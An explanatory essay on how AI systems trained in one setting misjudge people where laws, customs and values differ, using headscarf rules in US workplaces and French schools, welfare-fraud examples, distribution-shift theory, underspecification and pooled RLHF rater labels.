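# Why AI Trained in Narrow Settings Makes Unfair Judgments Where Laws, Customs and Values Differ

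## How laws, customs and values decide what counts as a right judgment

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems judge people and their conduct. Welfare agencies use them to pick out claims that look fraudulent, social media companies to find posts that break the rules, and employers to sort applicants. Members of the public ask chatbots whether some behaviour is acceptable. The right judgment often depends on where the question comes up, because laws, customs and values differ. But a system learns from examples that come from only some places, so it can make errors its developers never measured when it judges people elsewhere.

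A *setting* is a place, community or institution with its own laws, customs and values. The *training setting* supplies the data a system learns from, and the *setting of use* is where it makes judgments. A *norm* is a shared rule, written or unwritten, about what conduct is acceptable in a given situation. A *law* is a norm that a public authority makes and enforces. A *custom* is a norm that nobody enacted but that people keep because those around them keep it and expect it of them. People who break a custom usually face a disapproving look or remark. A *value* is a belief about what is good or worth protecting, such as religious freedom or equality, and is more general than a norm. People appeal to values when they write laws, defend customs or decide which of two norms should give way.

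In practice the three are hard to pull apart, even in something as small as a rule about hats.

### A headscarf and a rule against headwear

A clothing shop in the United States forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads. One applicant arrives in a baseball cap and another in a hijab, the headscarf that many Muslim women wear. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to test language models (AI systems that produce text) by asking which of the two the shop may refuse to allow. Under US law the answer is the cap, although the shop's rule, read literally, covers both.

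Abercrombie & Fitch's dress rule came from custom. The clothing chain's "look policy" banned caps as too informal for its image but never defined the word, according to an account of the case on JD Supra, a legal news site. Whether a headscarf counts as a "cap" or looks informal depends on shared habit, and many people would say it is neither. The company still turned down Samantha Elauf, an applicant who wore a headscarf.

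Federal law then overrides the shop's preferences. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers with 15 or more staff to accommodate religious practice unless that would cause "undue hardship". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, worked through a similar case in *Questions And Answers About Employer Responsibilities Concerning The Employment Of Muslims, Arabs*, a fact sheet for employers. Susan, a clerical worker from a temp agency, wears a hijab at a client's front desk, and the client complains that it breaks the dress code and presents the "wrong image". According to the EEOC, the client must make an exception, and customers' preferences, real or imagined, do not count as hardship. The EEOC's *Fact Sheet on Religious Garb and Grooming in the Workplace* gives the general position that employers must make such exceptions "in most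 instances".

Courts have been less uniform. Some have accepted harm to a company's public image as a hardship. The EEOC (2025) acknowledges this in its guidance but warns employers that relying on "image" may itself be discrimination. The meaning of "hardship" has also changed. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a postal worker who would not work on Sundays, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer refusing a request must show "substantial increased costs" in relation to its particular business. Until then, many lower courts had let employers refuse whenever the cost was more than trifling. An employer could therefore have refused a request lawfully in 2022, as the local court read the statute, and unlawfully a year later, although the statute's wording had not changed.

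Elauf won her case in the Supreme Court in 2015, but the justices' disagreement shows how values affect legal judgments. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion, quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Abercrombie & Fitch Stores, Inc*, said that Title VII requires more than "mere neutrality" towards religious practice and gives it "favored treatment". Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in part, considered the look policy neutral and therefore not intentional discrimination. They disagreed partly about how to read the statute, but also about whether equal treatment means applying one rule to everyone or making exceptions for people the rule burdens, which facts about headscarves cannot settle.

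A pupil may not wear the same scarf in a French state school, where a law of 15 March 2004 forbids pupils to wear signs or dress that conspicuously display a religious affiliation. *La laïcité à l'école* (2024), a booklet by the Conseil des sages de la laïcité, a council attached to the French education ministry, gives the reasons for the ban. (*Laïcité* is the French constitutional principle of secularism.) The government presented the ban as a protection of conscience, on the grounds that conspicuous religious display can put pressure on other pupils and that families may press girls to cover their hair. French law therefore invokes nearly the same value as American law, which protects the conscience of the woman who wears the scarf, but it reaches the opposite result because it gives more weight to the pressure on everyone in the classroom.

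The French rule also depends heavily on custom, because the law contains no fixed list of garments. Pupils may wear discreet religious signs, but not a Muslim veil, a kippa or a cross of plainly excessive size. Staff recognise a forbidden sign by what the Conseil des sages de la laïcité calls a "perception communément partagée", a commonly shared perception of what the garment means. A pupil's own assurance that it has no religious meaning is not enough. In August 2023 the education minister applied the law to the abaya and the qamis, two kinds of long loose garment that the 2004 text never mentions. Part of what the law forbids can therefore change without a vote in parliament if people in France come to see a garment differently.

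The French answer has also changed over time and is still disputed. In 1989 the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, advised that religious signs were not in themselves incompatible with *laïcité*, and until 2004 courts struck down school rules that banned them outright. Barbarit (2026) reported in *Sanctionner le port du voile par une amende* that the National Rally, Marine Le Pen's party, will keep a ban on the veil in its programme for the 2027 presidential election, although the Constitutional Council would very probably strike it down.

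A setting is often much smaller than a country, so "America allows it, France forbids it" is too simple a summary. The American rules above concern employers, while the French law concerns pupils. The 2004 law does not cover pupils at private schools or most university students. A state school pupil on a work placement follows the company's rules instead, so she may be allowed to wear a scarf there that she cannot wear at school. Parents are also exempt, but an appeal court in Lyon held in 2019 that a parent who does something like a teacher's job in school owes the same neutrality as a teacher. American law also varies by institution. A synagogue may choose an executive director by religion, but a clothing shop may not hire that way. A courtroom has its own rule about hats, which the judge enforces. A family where the grandfather wants bare heads at dinner also has a norm, though no law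 requires it.

### How a system learns a judgment

A programmer could write a dress code into software line by line. Most current systems learn instead. The developer gathers cases, say photographs of shop staff, and attaches to each a *label*, the answer that the system should produce: "complies" or "breaks the code". Labels may come from old records, such as managers' past decisions, or from *raters*, people whom the developer pays to judge the cases. During training the system computes an answer for each photograph from a large set of adjustable numbers. A procedure compares the answer with the label, nudges the numbers so as to shrink the gap, and repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, training searches for the function *f* that makes the average penalty smallest:

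(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n photographs, yᵢ is its label, and L is the penalty for a mismatch between the system's answer and the label.

That expression includes neither the dress code nor Title VII. Laws, customs and values affect the system only through the labels, and only where the training cases happen to involve them. Suppose nobody in 10,000 photographs wears a hijab. Then the rules "nothing on the head" and "nothing on the head except religious dress" fit the labels equally well, and nothing in the penalty favours the lawful one. The system's judgment of the first hijab it processes will depend on something like how closely the scarf looks like a cap in the picture. If the developer adds photographs of hijabs labelled "complies", the system can learn an exception for hijabs, but perhaps nothing about Sikh turbans.

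A system can also judge unfairly when its data lack a fact the law depends on. A photograph of a woman in a headscarf in a French school corridor may not show whether she is a pupil, and so breaking the law, or a pupil's mother. If 90 of every 100 such women in the training data were pupils in breach, a system that must give the same answer for indistinguishable pictures will make the fewest errors by always answering "breach". It will then wrongly flag the ten mothers, and training it on more photographs of the same kind will not help. The labels also depend on the raters' own norms and on whether the developer asked them what the picture shows or whether it breaks a rule.

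Developers can easily miss all of this. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes how developers usually choose a way to represent the cases and label the outcomes, then check accuracy on new data from the same source. A system can do very well on that check and still do badly in another town. Selbst and colleagues call the habit of moving a tool from one social context to another the "Portability Trap", and they think even two court jurisdictions may differ too much in their fairness concerns for a tool to transfer well. Methods for adapting a system to new data treat a new context as a change in the statistics of cases and labels (a *distribution shift*), which Selbst and colleagues think leaves out most of what changes. Their argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how often transfers fail.

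Large language models learn from enormous quantities of text before people's ratings refine them, and that text includes statutes, court rulings and newspaper arguments about headscarves. Their training data therefore often reveal a setting's rules, at least where people have written those rules down and published them. Only experiments can show whether a model then applies the rules of the setting at hand.

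### Factual errors, norm errors and unequal errors

Suppose the system flags a woman at the shop's till. It may have mistaken her dark hair for a hat, which is a *factual error* and would be just as wrong in Paris as in Ohio. Or it may have correctly identified her hijab but applied a ban from French classrooms. This is an *error about the local norm*, because the facts are right but the judgment is wrong. Sharper photographs would fix the first error, but fixing the second would take local labels or a statement of the local rule.

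An *error that falls more heavily on one group* only becomes visible when someone counts across many cases. Mistakes of fact can fall unevenly, for instance if a camera works badly on dark fabric, and so can mistakes about norms. Other mistakes might bother every group about equally, such as wrongly objecting to visible tattoos. A burden can also be uneven without any error. A system that applied the 2004 law flawlessly would stop veils and kippas and let small crosses through. Anyone who thinks that unfair is objecting to the law, so retraining the system is the wrong remedy.

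Researchers measure fairness by comparing rates between groups. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent people whom the system flags, and the *true positive rate* is the share of rule-breakers whom it flags. A system meets *demographic parity* when each group receives a given decision at the same rate. It meets *equalized odds* when the true and false positive rates are each the same for every group.

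Suppose a shop chain uses an AI system trained in a place that bans all headwear. The system flags every employee whose head is covered, and it makes no factual errors.

| | Muslim staff | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 100 |
| In a baseball cap | 10 | 20 |
| In a hijab | 40 | 0 |
| Bareheaded | 50 | 80 |
| Share with a flag | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate, under either norm | 100% | 100% |
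| False positive rate, if the norm exempts the hijab | 40 of 90 (44%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| False positive rate, if the norm bans all headwear | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |

The system fails demographic parity because it flags 50% of the Muslim employees and 20% of the others. Whether it also fails equalized odds depends on whose norm defines the right answers. By the American norm, of the employees who did nothing wrong, it flags 44% of the Muslims and none of the others. By the norm of the training setting, the same flags contain no mistakes, so an auditor who took the right answers from there would report that equalized odds holds.

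Suppose the chain then fixes the system so that it no longer flags hijabs. It flags 10 Muslim employees and 20 others, all for wearing caps, and equalized odds holds under the American norm. Demographic parity still fails because more of the other staff wore caps, so the system flags 20% of them but only 10% of Muslim employees. To equalise the rates, the chain would have to flag ten Muslim employees who broke no rule or ignore ten other employees who wore caps.

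There is no mathematical way to choose between such measures, as Selbst and colleagues point out. Which errors matter most depends partly on the setting. When software screens résumés, a wrong rejection shuts a candidate out, while a wrong acceptance only gives the employer a little extra work at the interview stage. In a criminal court, a false positive can keep someone locked up. Whether a decision is legal also depends on the reason for it, which none of these rates measures. An employer who dismisses someone because of their race breaks the law, but may be allowed to dismiss the same person for another reason.

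Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 published fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models and found that 32 were built on the assumption that a fair model treats groups alike. But a model that treats the cap and the hijab alike gets the question about the shop wrong. Wang and colleagues use the term *difference awareness* for a model's ability to treat groups differently where law, fact or a stated value calls for it. A good score on most of the older benchmarks is no evidence of that ability.

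### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied the mismatch between settings in several ways, and one kind of evidence can rarely replace another. A theoretical argument can prove that errors must follow from certain assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold in a particular welfare office. Training experiments change one thing at a time, such as the question that raters answer, so they can isolate a cause, though usually in an artificial task. Experiments on finished models can establish whether a model applies a rule its user has supplied, but mostly not why it fails. Surveys allow researchers to compare a model's answers with those of people in many countries, but an answer far from a country's average is not necessarily a mistake, since people within a country disagree and majorities can be wrong. Measurements of systems in use give error rates for real people, but a new place tends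 to bring new equipment and a new population as well as new norms, and their effects are hard to separate. Case reports and court rulings can establish that a harm happened and sometimes how, but not how common it is. Trials of remedies come closest to testing what causes the errors, because if local data, raters or rules reduce them, the lack of these was probably part of the cause.

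## Theory: why a rule learned in one setting fails in another

Researchers who study transfer between settings describe each setting by its probabilities. Let X be the facts in a person's file, G the person's group, and Y the right judgment, with Y = 1 if the person has broken the rule. The *joint distribution* gives the probability of every combination of X, G and Y. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use, and the main kinds differ in which part of it stays the same. P(Y | X, G) means the probability of Y for people with facts X in group G. The formulas for covariate and label shift below come from *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022).

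- *Covariate shift*: the mix of cases changes, but the right judgment of each case stays the same. P(X | G) differs between the settings and P(Y | X, G) does not.
- *Label shift*: the share of rule-breakers changes, but rule-breakers look the same as before, and so do people who keep the rule. P(Y | G) differs and P(X | Y, G) does not.
- *Concept shift*: the same facts call for a different judgment. P(Y | X, G) differs.

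A new law or custom produces concept shift, which means that some of the right answers change even though the cases are the same. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives the example of a system that predicts whether flu patients will end up in "remission" or with "complications". The people who assign the labels later start counting more things as complications, so the right label changes for some patients.

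### The multi-generation household

Suppose a welfare office pays a supplement to claimants who run their own household. Claimants who live with their parents or grown children are mostly not entitled to it, and some claim it anyway. The office trains a system on past investigations, and the only useful fact in the files is whether a claimant lives in a multi-generation household. (The example is invented, though Danish authorities have used welfare-fraud models that draw on people's living arrangements.)

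In the training setting, 5% of claimants in each of two groups live in multi-generation households. Of these claimants, 40% break the rule, compared with 5% of everyone else. The office considers a missed fraud four times as bad as a needless investigation, so the system flags anyone whose chance of breaking the rule is above 20%. It therefore flags everyone in a multi-generation household and nobody else.

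Among 10,000 claimants from either group, the system flags 500, of whom 200 have broken the rule and 300 have not. Another 9,025 innocent claimants live in other households, so the false positive rate is 300 out of 9,325, or about 3.2%. This rate and the true positive rate are the same for both groups, so an auditor would report that the system meets equalized odds.

Now another office adopts the system. There, 30% of group one live in multi-generation households, and still 5% of group two.

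| | Training setting, each group | In use, same rule, group one | In use, same rule, group two | In use, households permitted, group one | In use, households permitted, group two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Break the rule | 6.75% | 15.5% | 6.75% | 5% | 5% |
| True positive rate | 29.6% | 77.4% | 29.6% | 30% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 3.2% | 21.3% | 3.2% | 30% | 5% |
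| Flags that are correct | 40% | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |

If the rule is the same in both places, this is covariate shift. Flags are as reliable as before, since 40% of the people flagged have still broken the rule. But an innocent member of group one is now more than six times as likely to be investigated as an innocent member of group two. The rates were equal in training because the two groups had the same living arrangements, and the developers had no reason to notice that the result depended on this.

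If the local law lets multi-generation households keep the supplement, only the 5% of claimants who break some other rule are in the wrong, whatever their household. The false positive rates rise to 30% and 5%. Flagged claimants are now no more likely to have broken a rule than unflagged ones, so the office could do as well by choosing claimants at random. Of 3,000 flags in group one, 2,850 fall on innocent people.

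This last case combines concept shift with covariate shift, and the combination makes the errors unequal. If the law had changed while 5% of each group lived in such households, both false positive rates would have been 5%. Equalized odds would still have held even though 95% of the flags were wrong, so an auditor who only compares groups can miss a changed rule.

Label shift behaves differently again. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied the version in which rule-breaking becomes more common in one group than in another, while rule-breakers and innocent people in each group look the same as before. Since true and false positive rates depend only on what those people look like, both rates carry over to the new setting unchanged, and so does equalized odds. Demographic parity does not, because the share of a group that the system flags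 is

flag rate = π × (true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate)

where π is the share who break the rule. If π in group one rose from 6.75% to 20% in this way, the system would flag 8.5% of that group and still 5% of group two. Asiaee and Aryan proved that a system which does better than chance in both groups cannot keep demographic parity when π changes, unless the changes in the two groups happen to stand in one exact ratio.

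Their assumption suits diseases, because a patient's symptoms stay much the same however common the illness becomes, but it fits changes in the law poorly. When the law begins to permit multi-generation households, people who used to count as rule-breakers now count as innocent, so the typical characteristics of the innocent group change.

### More data, and data without answers

A larger training set makes the system's estimates more precise. With 1,000 multi-generation households in the data, the estimate that 40% of them break the rule has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. With 100,000, the standard error falls to about 0.15 points. Where the law permits these households, the true figure is 5%, and the extra 99,000 cases don't bring the estimate any closer to it.

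More data would not help under covariate shift either, because the 40% figure is already correct. As with the mothers in the French school corridor, the files lack a fact, such as who pays the rent, that would separate the 1,800 innocent claimants in group one's multi-generation households from the other 1,200. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in P(Y | X) are common in tables of records because variables like this are missing. Such changes are less common in image recognition, where people in different places mostly agree on what a picture shows. Local law is also a missing variable, because it affects the right answer but appears in nobody's file.

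The second office could send over its own claimants' files without saying who broke the rule. Such *unlabelled* data are easy to collect, and they would reveal the household mix of 30% and 5%. If the developers were sure that the rule was the same, they could work out the 21.3% false positive rate before anyone used the system. But they could not learn from the files whether the rule was the same, because a file that records three generations at one address looks identical under either law.

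Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if a developer has perfect knowledge of the training setting's joint distribution and of the distribution of the facts X in the setting of use, they can work out an arbitrary system's accuracy in use only if some further assumption determines P(Y | X) there. Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions, but they lead to different answers, and the developer cannot tell from the data which to make.

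Suppose the second office's files had shown 10% of group one in multi-generation households:

- Under covariate shift, 8.5% of the group break the rule and the false positive rate is 6.6%.
- Under label shift, 25.7% break the rule and the false positive rate is still 3.2%.
- If the law permits such households, 5% break the rule and the false positive rate is 10%.

The files are the same in all three cases, though they can sometimes be used to rule out an explanation. The 30% in the main example is slightly too high for label shift. Only 29.6% of rule-breakers in the training setting live in multi-generation households, so under label shift the share could not reach 30% even if everyone in the group were breaking the rule. But no household mix can rule out a change in the law.

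Garg and colleagues also built a practical tool for estimating accuracy without labels. It chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it in the training setting equals the system's accuracy there. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then its estimate of accuracy in the new setting. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it would give the welfare office the same estimate under either law, because the system's confidence depends only on the files. Garg and colleagues state that their method, like every other, must fail on some kinds of shift.

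The same problem affects monitoring that records how much each fact contributes to a deployed model's outputs and raises an alarm if the pattern changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) includes a worked example in which this method misses concept shift. The explanations don't change because the model and its inputs are still the same.

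The office needs answers from the new setting, but it may not need many. If investigators there looked into 50 multi-generation households and applied local law, they would expect to find about 20 rule-breakers if the old rule held there, and two or three if the new one did. Those 50 cases would show which rule applies, which 100,000 cases from the training setting could not do. The investigators would have to judge the cases afresh, because copying the first office's manual would produce 50 more labels for the wrong rule.

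### A limit on how unfair a transferred system can become

Even without local answers, a developer may be able to work out how bad things could get. Chen and colleagues derived a limit of the following form:

disparity in use ≤ disparity in training + L · B

*Disparity* is the gap between groups in whichever rate the developer cares about, such as the share of people flagged. *B* lists, for each group, the furthest its distribution could move between the settings. *L* lists, for each group, the most that disparity can grow per unit of that movement. Multiplying the two numbers for each group and adding up the products gives L · B, the most that disparity can grow in total, just as a car that never exceeds 100 kilometres an hour can travel at most 200 kilometres in two hours.

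For label shift and demographic parity with two groups, B is the change in each group's share of rule-breakers, and L is the difference between its true and false positive rates. In the earlier example, group one's share rose by 13.25 percentage points, and L was 29.6% − 3.2%, or about 26.4 points. Their product is 3.5 points, which matches the gap that opened between 8.5% and 5%. A system that separated rule-breakers from the innocent more sharply would have a larger L. Chen and colleagues therefore point out that the more accurate a system is, the less its developer can promise about demographic parity elsewhere.

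Under covariate shift, each group adds √(β(1 − β)B) to the limit, where β is the share of the group flagged in training and B measures how unevenly the mix of cases has changed. In group one, multi-generation households are 6 times as common in the new setting as in training, and other households are about 0.74 times as common. B is the variance of these ratios, weighted by the training mix, which is about 1.316. Group one therefore adds √(0.05 × 0.95 × 1.316) = 0.25, and group two, which has not changed, adds nothing. The limit is 25 percentage points, exactly the real gap between 30% and 5%. The two match because the only fact that changed is the one the system uses. With many facts in each file, the limit is usually looser.

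Chen and colleagues tested their limits on records of about 1.6 million people from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, from 2014 to 2018. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and measured the gap between women and men. Then they applied classifiers from one state to other states, and classifiers from 2014 to the same state in 2018. The differences between states looked mostly like covariate shift, and the changes over time mostly like label shift, although neither fitted perfectly. The label-shift limit held over time and was of the right order of magnitude. Between states, the limit for demographic parity was useful only for some of the cut-offs a classifier might use to predict a high income.

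This is decent evidence that the mathematics holds for messy data, but nobody's rights depended on these classifiers. The test also involved no change of norm, because "earns more than $50,000" means the same in Ohio as in Texas.

The developer also has to know B beforehand. For a change in the household mix, a census or a batch of unlabelled files would supply it. B is harder to find for a change in the rule. The limit on flag rates is 25 points whether or not the law permits multi-generation households, because the system flags the same people either way, so the limit does not reflect the fact that 95% of the flags are wrong in one of the two cases. In its most general form the limit does cover changes in P(Y | X), but then B has to include how far the rule might have changed. An office that knew this would already know the most important thing about the new setting. Chen and colleagues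 add that their limits for covariate and label shift do not simply combine when both shifts happen together.

Later methods require less advance knowledge but rely on other assumptions. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) offers guarantees that hold for any proportion of the two groups in the population, so the developer doesn't need to know that proportion. In the paper's example, a model gives a favourable answer to 80% of one group and 40% of the other. As the second group grows from 0% to 100% of the population, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40%. This 40-point drop equals the model's gap in demographic parity, so a model with no gap would keep the same overall rate. But the calculation assumes that the people within each group, and the right answers about them, stay the same, and both can change at the second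 welfare office.

An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, allow the people within a group to change. They start from cases such as a medical model that was fair in one hospital and unfair in the next, and show how the average can hide the problem. Suppose a model treats two groups equally on scans from an old machine, but has a 20-point gap in error rates on scans from a new one. The overall gap is 2 points in a hospital where 10% of scans come from the new machine, and 18 points where 90% do. They use unlabelled local cases to train the model to give consistent answers when irrelevant details change, with extra weight on the groups where it does worst. This method transferred fairness well in their experiments. However, they consider only settings where a perfect judge would give the same answers in both places,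 which excludes concept shift.

### Models that tie on the test and diverge in use

In the cases so far, anyone who knew the system's rule and the new setting could have predicted its errors. But developers often do not know which rule the system has learned, because several rules fit the data equally well. This was the problem with the 10,000 photographs in which nobody wore a hijab.

Suppose that in the training setting every multi-generation household has at least five members and no other household does. One training run may produce a system that relies on the number of generations, and another may produce one that relies on the number of people. The two systems agree on every case in the training setting, so no test there can tell them apart. Now suppose that in the setting of use a quarter of group two are couples with three or more children and no grandparent at home. The first system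 flags 5% of group two and the second flags 30%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training setting. They distinguish this from the case where the training data favour a bad rule, so that retraining the system reproduces the same fault. With underspecification, the fault may appear or disappear depending on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

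In their clearest demonstration, they built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye from DNA, using data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of a cluster and predict about equally well. The models used different variants from each cluster and performed almost identically on British people. Their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British", and a model's rank on the British test was only weakly related to its rank on the non-British test (a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order). The model built with the usual method of choosing variants did no better than the others on the non-British data.

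The team also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions differed only in their random starting points, and all did about equally well on the standard test. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many other occupations. The ratings followed the actual share of women in each American occupation fairly closely in some versions, with a correlation of 0.7, and only loosely in others, at 0.3. Versions with similar test scores could therefore differ considerably in how much of the American division of labour between men and women they had absorbed.

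A similar experiment on skin conditions is less convincing. Ten identically trained image models differed in accuracy within skin types, but the variation was larger than chance would readily explain for only one of the four types (p = 0.03). One such result in four comparisons could easily be luck, and D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

BERT had 340 million parameters, very few by current standards, so these differences may be larger or smaller in newer models. The argument still applies to models of any size, because when two rules agree on all the training cases, something other than the data determines which one the model learns.

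Underspecification is in one respect easier to fix than concept shift. Some of the models that score equally well on the test may also work well in the new setting, and a trial there would identify them. Under concept shift, as when the local law contradicts the training labels, every model that fits those labels well is wrong there.

### Raters from two settings and a single answer

Developers often collect labels from several places to avoid a narrow training set. This helps only if they record where each label came from.

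Suppose 70% of the labels for multi-generation households come from offices where these households break the rule, and 30% from offices where they do not. Every rater applies the local law correctly. The developer pools the labels and drops the column that names the office. If the system answers "breaks the rule" with probability p, the share of labels it agrees with is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. The most accurate system therefore always answers "breaks the rule", so it misjudges every multi-generation household from the offices where these households comply with the law.

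No single case was hard, although the system's score of 70% might suggest a mediocre system facing a hard problem. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not change its answer, and neither would raising the smaller setting's share to 49%. At 51%, the answer would flip and become wrong for everyone in the other setting. Reporting "70% likely to break the rule" would be more candid, but it would still mislead a caseworker, who would read the number as doubt about the claimant when it reflects where the raters worked. If the office's name were restored as an input, the system could get every case right.

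Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed this problem for chatbots. Developers commonly tune these by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score that predicts the comparisons, and the chatbot then trains to produce answers with high scores. The standard formula assumes that each answer a has one score u(a), and that people prefer a to b with probability

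e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but the reward model does not receive. Examples would be a rater's country, income, or criterion for choosing.

They proved that, with hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others on average. With only two possible answers, this is majority rule, as with the 70% and the 30%. With three or more, an answer that beats every other can still lose. Imagine three replies to a question about headscarves at work: "your employer must allow it", "ask your manager" and "it isn't allowed". Suppose 60% of raters prefer them in that order, while the other 40% like "ask your manager" best and "must allow it" least. "Must allow it" beats each of the other replies by 60 to 40, so it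 averages 60%. "Ask your manager" gets 40% against "must allow it" but 100% against "it isn't allowed", so it averages 70% and wins. Without the third reply, "must allow it" would have won. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick the option that beats every other among the known defects that RLHF inherits from Borda count.

A vote can also fail to reflect how much the outcome matters to each person. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot that advises on college admissions and asks its users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of its customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth −1 point to the 80% of users who find it a nuisance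 and 20 points to the other 20%. Mentioning it is then worth 3.2 points on average, but it still loses the vote by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone, even unlimited ones, when raters say only which answer they prefer and not how strongly.

The theorem assumes an idealised reward model that is trained on unlimited, randomly chosen pairs of answers and can give any answer any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce an immense range of related answers and changes while people are still rating it. Borda count therefore probably describes real chatbots only roughly. The simpler point about pooled labels does not depend on any of those assumptions.

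Developers can at least detect when their raters are divided by something the data doesn't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that give each answer a spread of scores, and tried them on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. When a model was trained on only one half, the text of the answers accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the half. When it was trained on both halves without labels to distinguish them, the figure fell to 53%. From a drop like that, a developer could tell that the raters were applying different standards, but not which standard a particular user lives under.

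### The portability trap

Selbst and colleagues doubt that a shift in a joint distribution can capture everything that changes between settings. Machine learning practitioners group problems by task, so they use the same yes-or-no method to predict who will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee, and programmers learn to admire code that works anywhere. To show what the designers of such code can overlook, Selbst and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how people would meter and pay for the electricity.

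Taken literally, the objection is too strong, because concept shift can represent any change in the right answers, however drastic. The new law on multi-generation households only changes the values of P(Y | X), and the table of false positive rates shows its effects correctly. The difficulty in that example was that nobody could learn the new values without local answers.

Selbst and colleagues make a stronger argument about what fairness means. They describe it as procedural, contextual and politically contestable, and each of these properties is a problem for a formula in X, G and Y.

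Fairness depends partly on procedure. Suppose two welfare offices have identical claimants, laws and flags, but one responds to a flag with a phone call and the other stops payments until the claimant proves her innocence. Every fairness measure computed from the joint distribution is the same for both, yet hardly anyone would call them equally fair. Procedure also matters in American employment law. The EEOC's "80% rule" compares how often an employer selects people from different groups, and computer scientists have turned it into a fairness measure. Selbst and colleagues point out that in law this comparison is only the first step. The employer may then show that its test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the other side may show that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less.

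Context already matters when an auditor chooses G, the groups to compare. The formulas compare two groups but contain no reason for choosing those groups over, say, tenants and homeowners. Selbst and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who argues that people draw distinctions all the time and that only a society's culture determines which are wrongful. An audit designed for the training setting may therefore compare the wrong groups elsewhere and find no unfairness.

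Disputes over a rule affect Y, because all the calculations above depend on each case having a right answer, even if the developers don't know it. Where citizens, courts and ministers are still arguing about a rule, anyone who labels a case takes one side. "Code calcifies", as Selbst and colleagues put it, while legislation and court cases keep changing what the law counts as discrimination.

A possible fix is to include the context in the model's input. The system could be given an input C, which records whether local law permits multi-generation households, and trained to predict Y from X and C together. P(Y | X, C) is then the same in both offices. The apparent concept shift becomes covariate shift, because only the value of C differs between the settings. The same fix works for the pooled labels, with the name of the office as C.

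For settled rules, this reply answers much of the portability trap, but it works only if the system has learned what C means. If every training case comes from offices that forbid such households, C has the same value throughout. "Flag these households" and "flag these households where the law forbids them" then fit the data equally well, so the system is underspecified, because the data don't determine which rule it learns. The usual mathematics of covariate shift doesn't help, because it requires that every kind of case in the setting of use also occurs in training. An and colleagues likewise call a model's performance unpredictable on values absent from its training data. Language models may escape this problem, since their training text includes so many laws.

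Somebody must also be able to write C down. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025), which extends the work of Selbst and colleagues, argues that this is often impossible because people continually negotiate, dispute and reinterpret context, so it is not a fixed set of facts. It adds that whoever decides what counts as relevant exercises political power. The French rule on religious dress in schools fits this description. A model given the full text of the 2004 law would not have found the abaya mentioned in it.

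But De Troya and colleagues argue from concepts and from a case study of one public tender for job-recommendation software, which cannot show how often a written description of the context would be good enough. It probably would be for a clear statutory exemption. A developer can also update the description. The minister's decision to ban the abaya was public, so a model could have received it the same week. Human officials also have to apply vague or disputed rules, and they too work from a summary of the context that somebody else wrote.

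It would help less with a claimant whose mother stays with her four nights a week. The claimant, the caseworker and eventually a tribunal may disagree about whether that makes a multi-generation household. The input can record the tribunal's decision once there is one. Until then, someone at the office has to choose a value for C, and the claimant needs a way to find out which value was chosen and to object.

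## Experiments on training: what labels and narrow data teach a model

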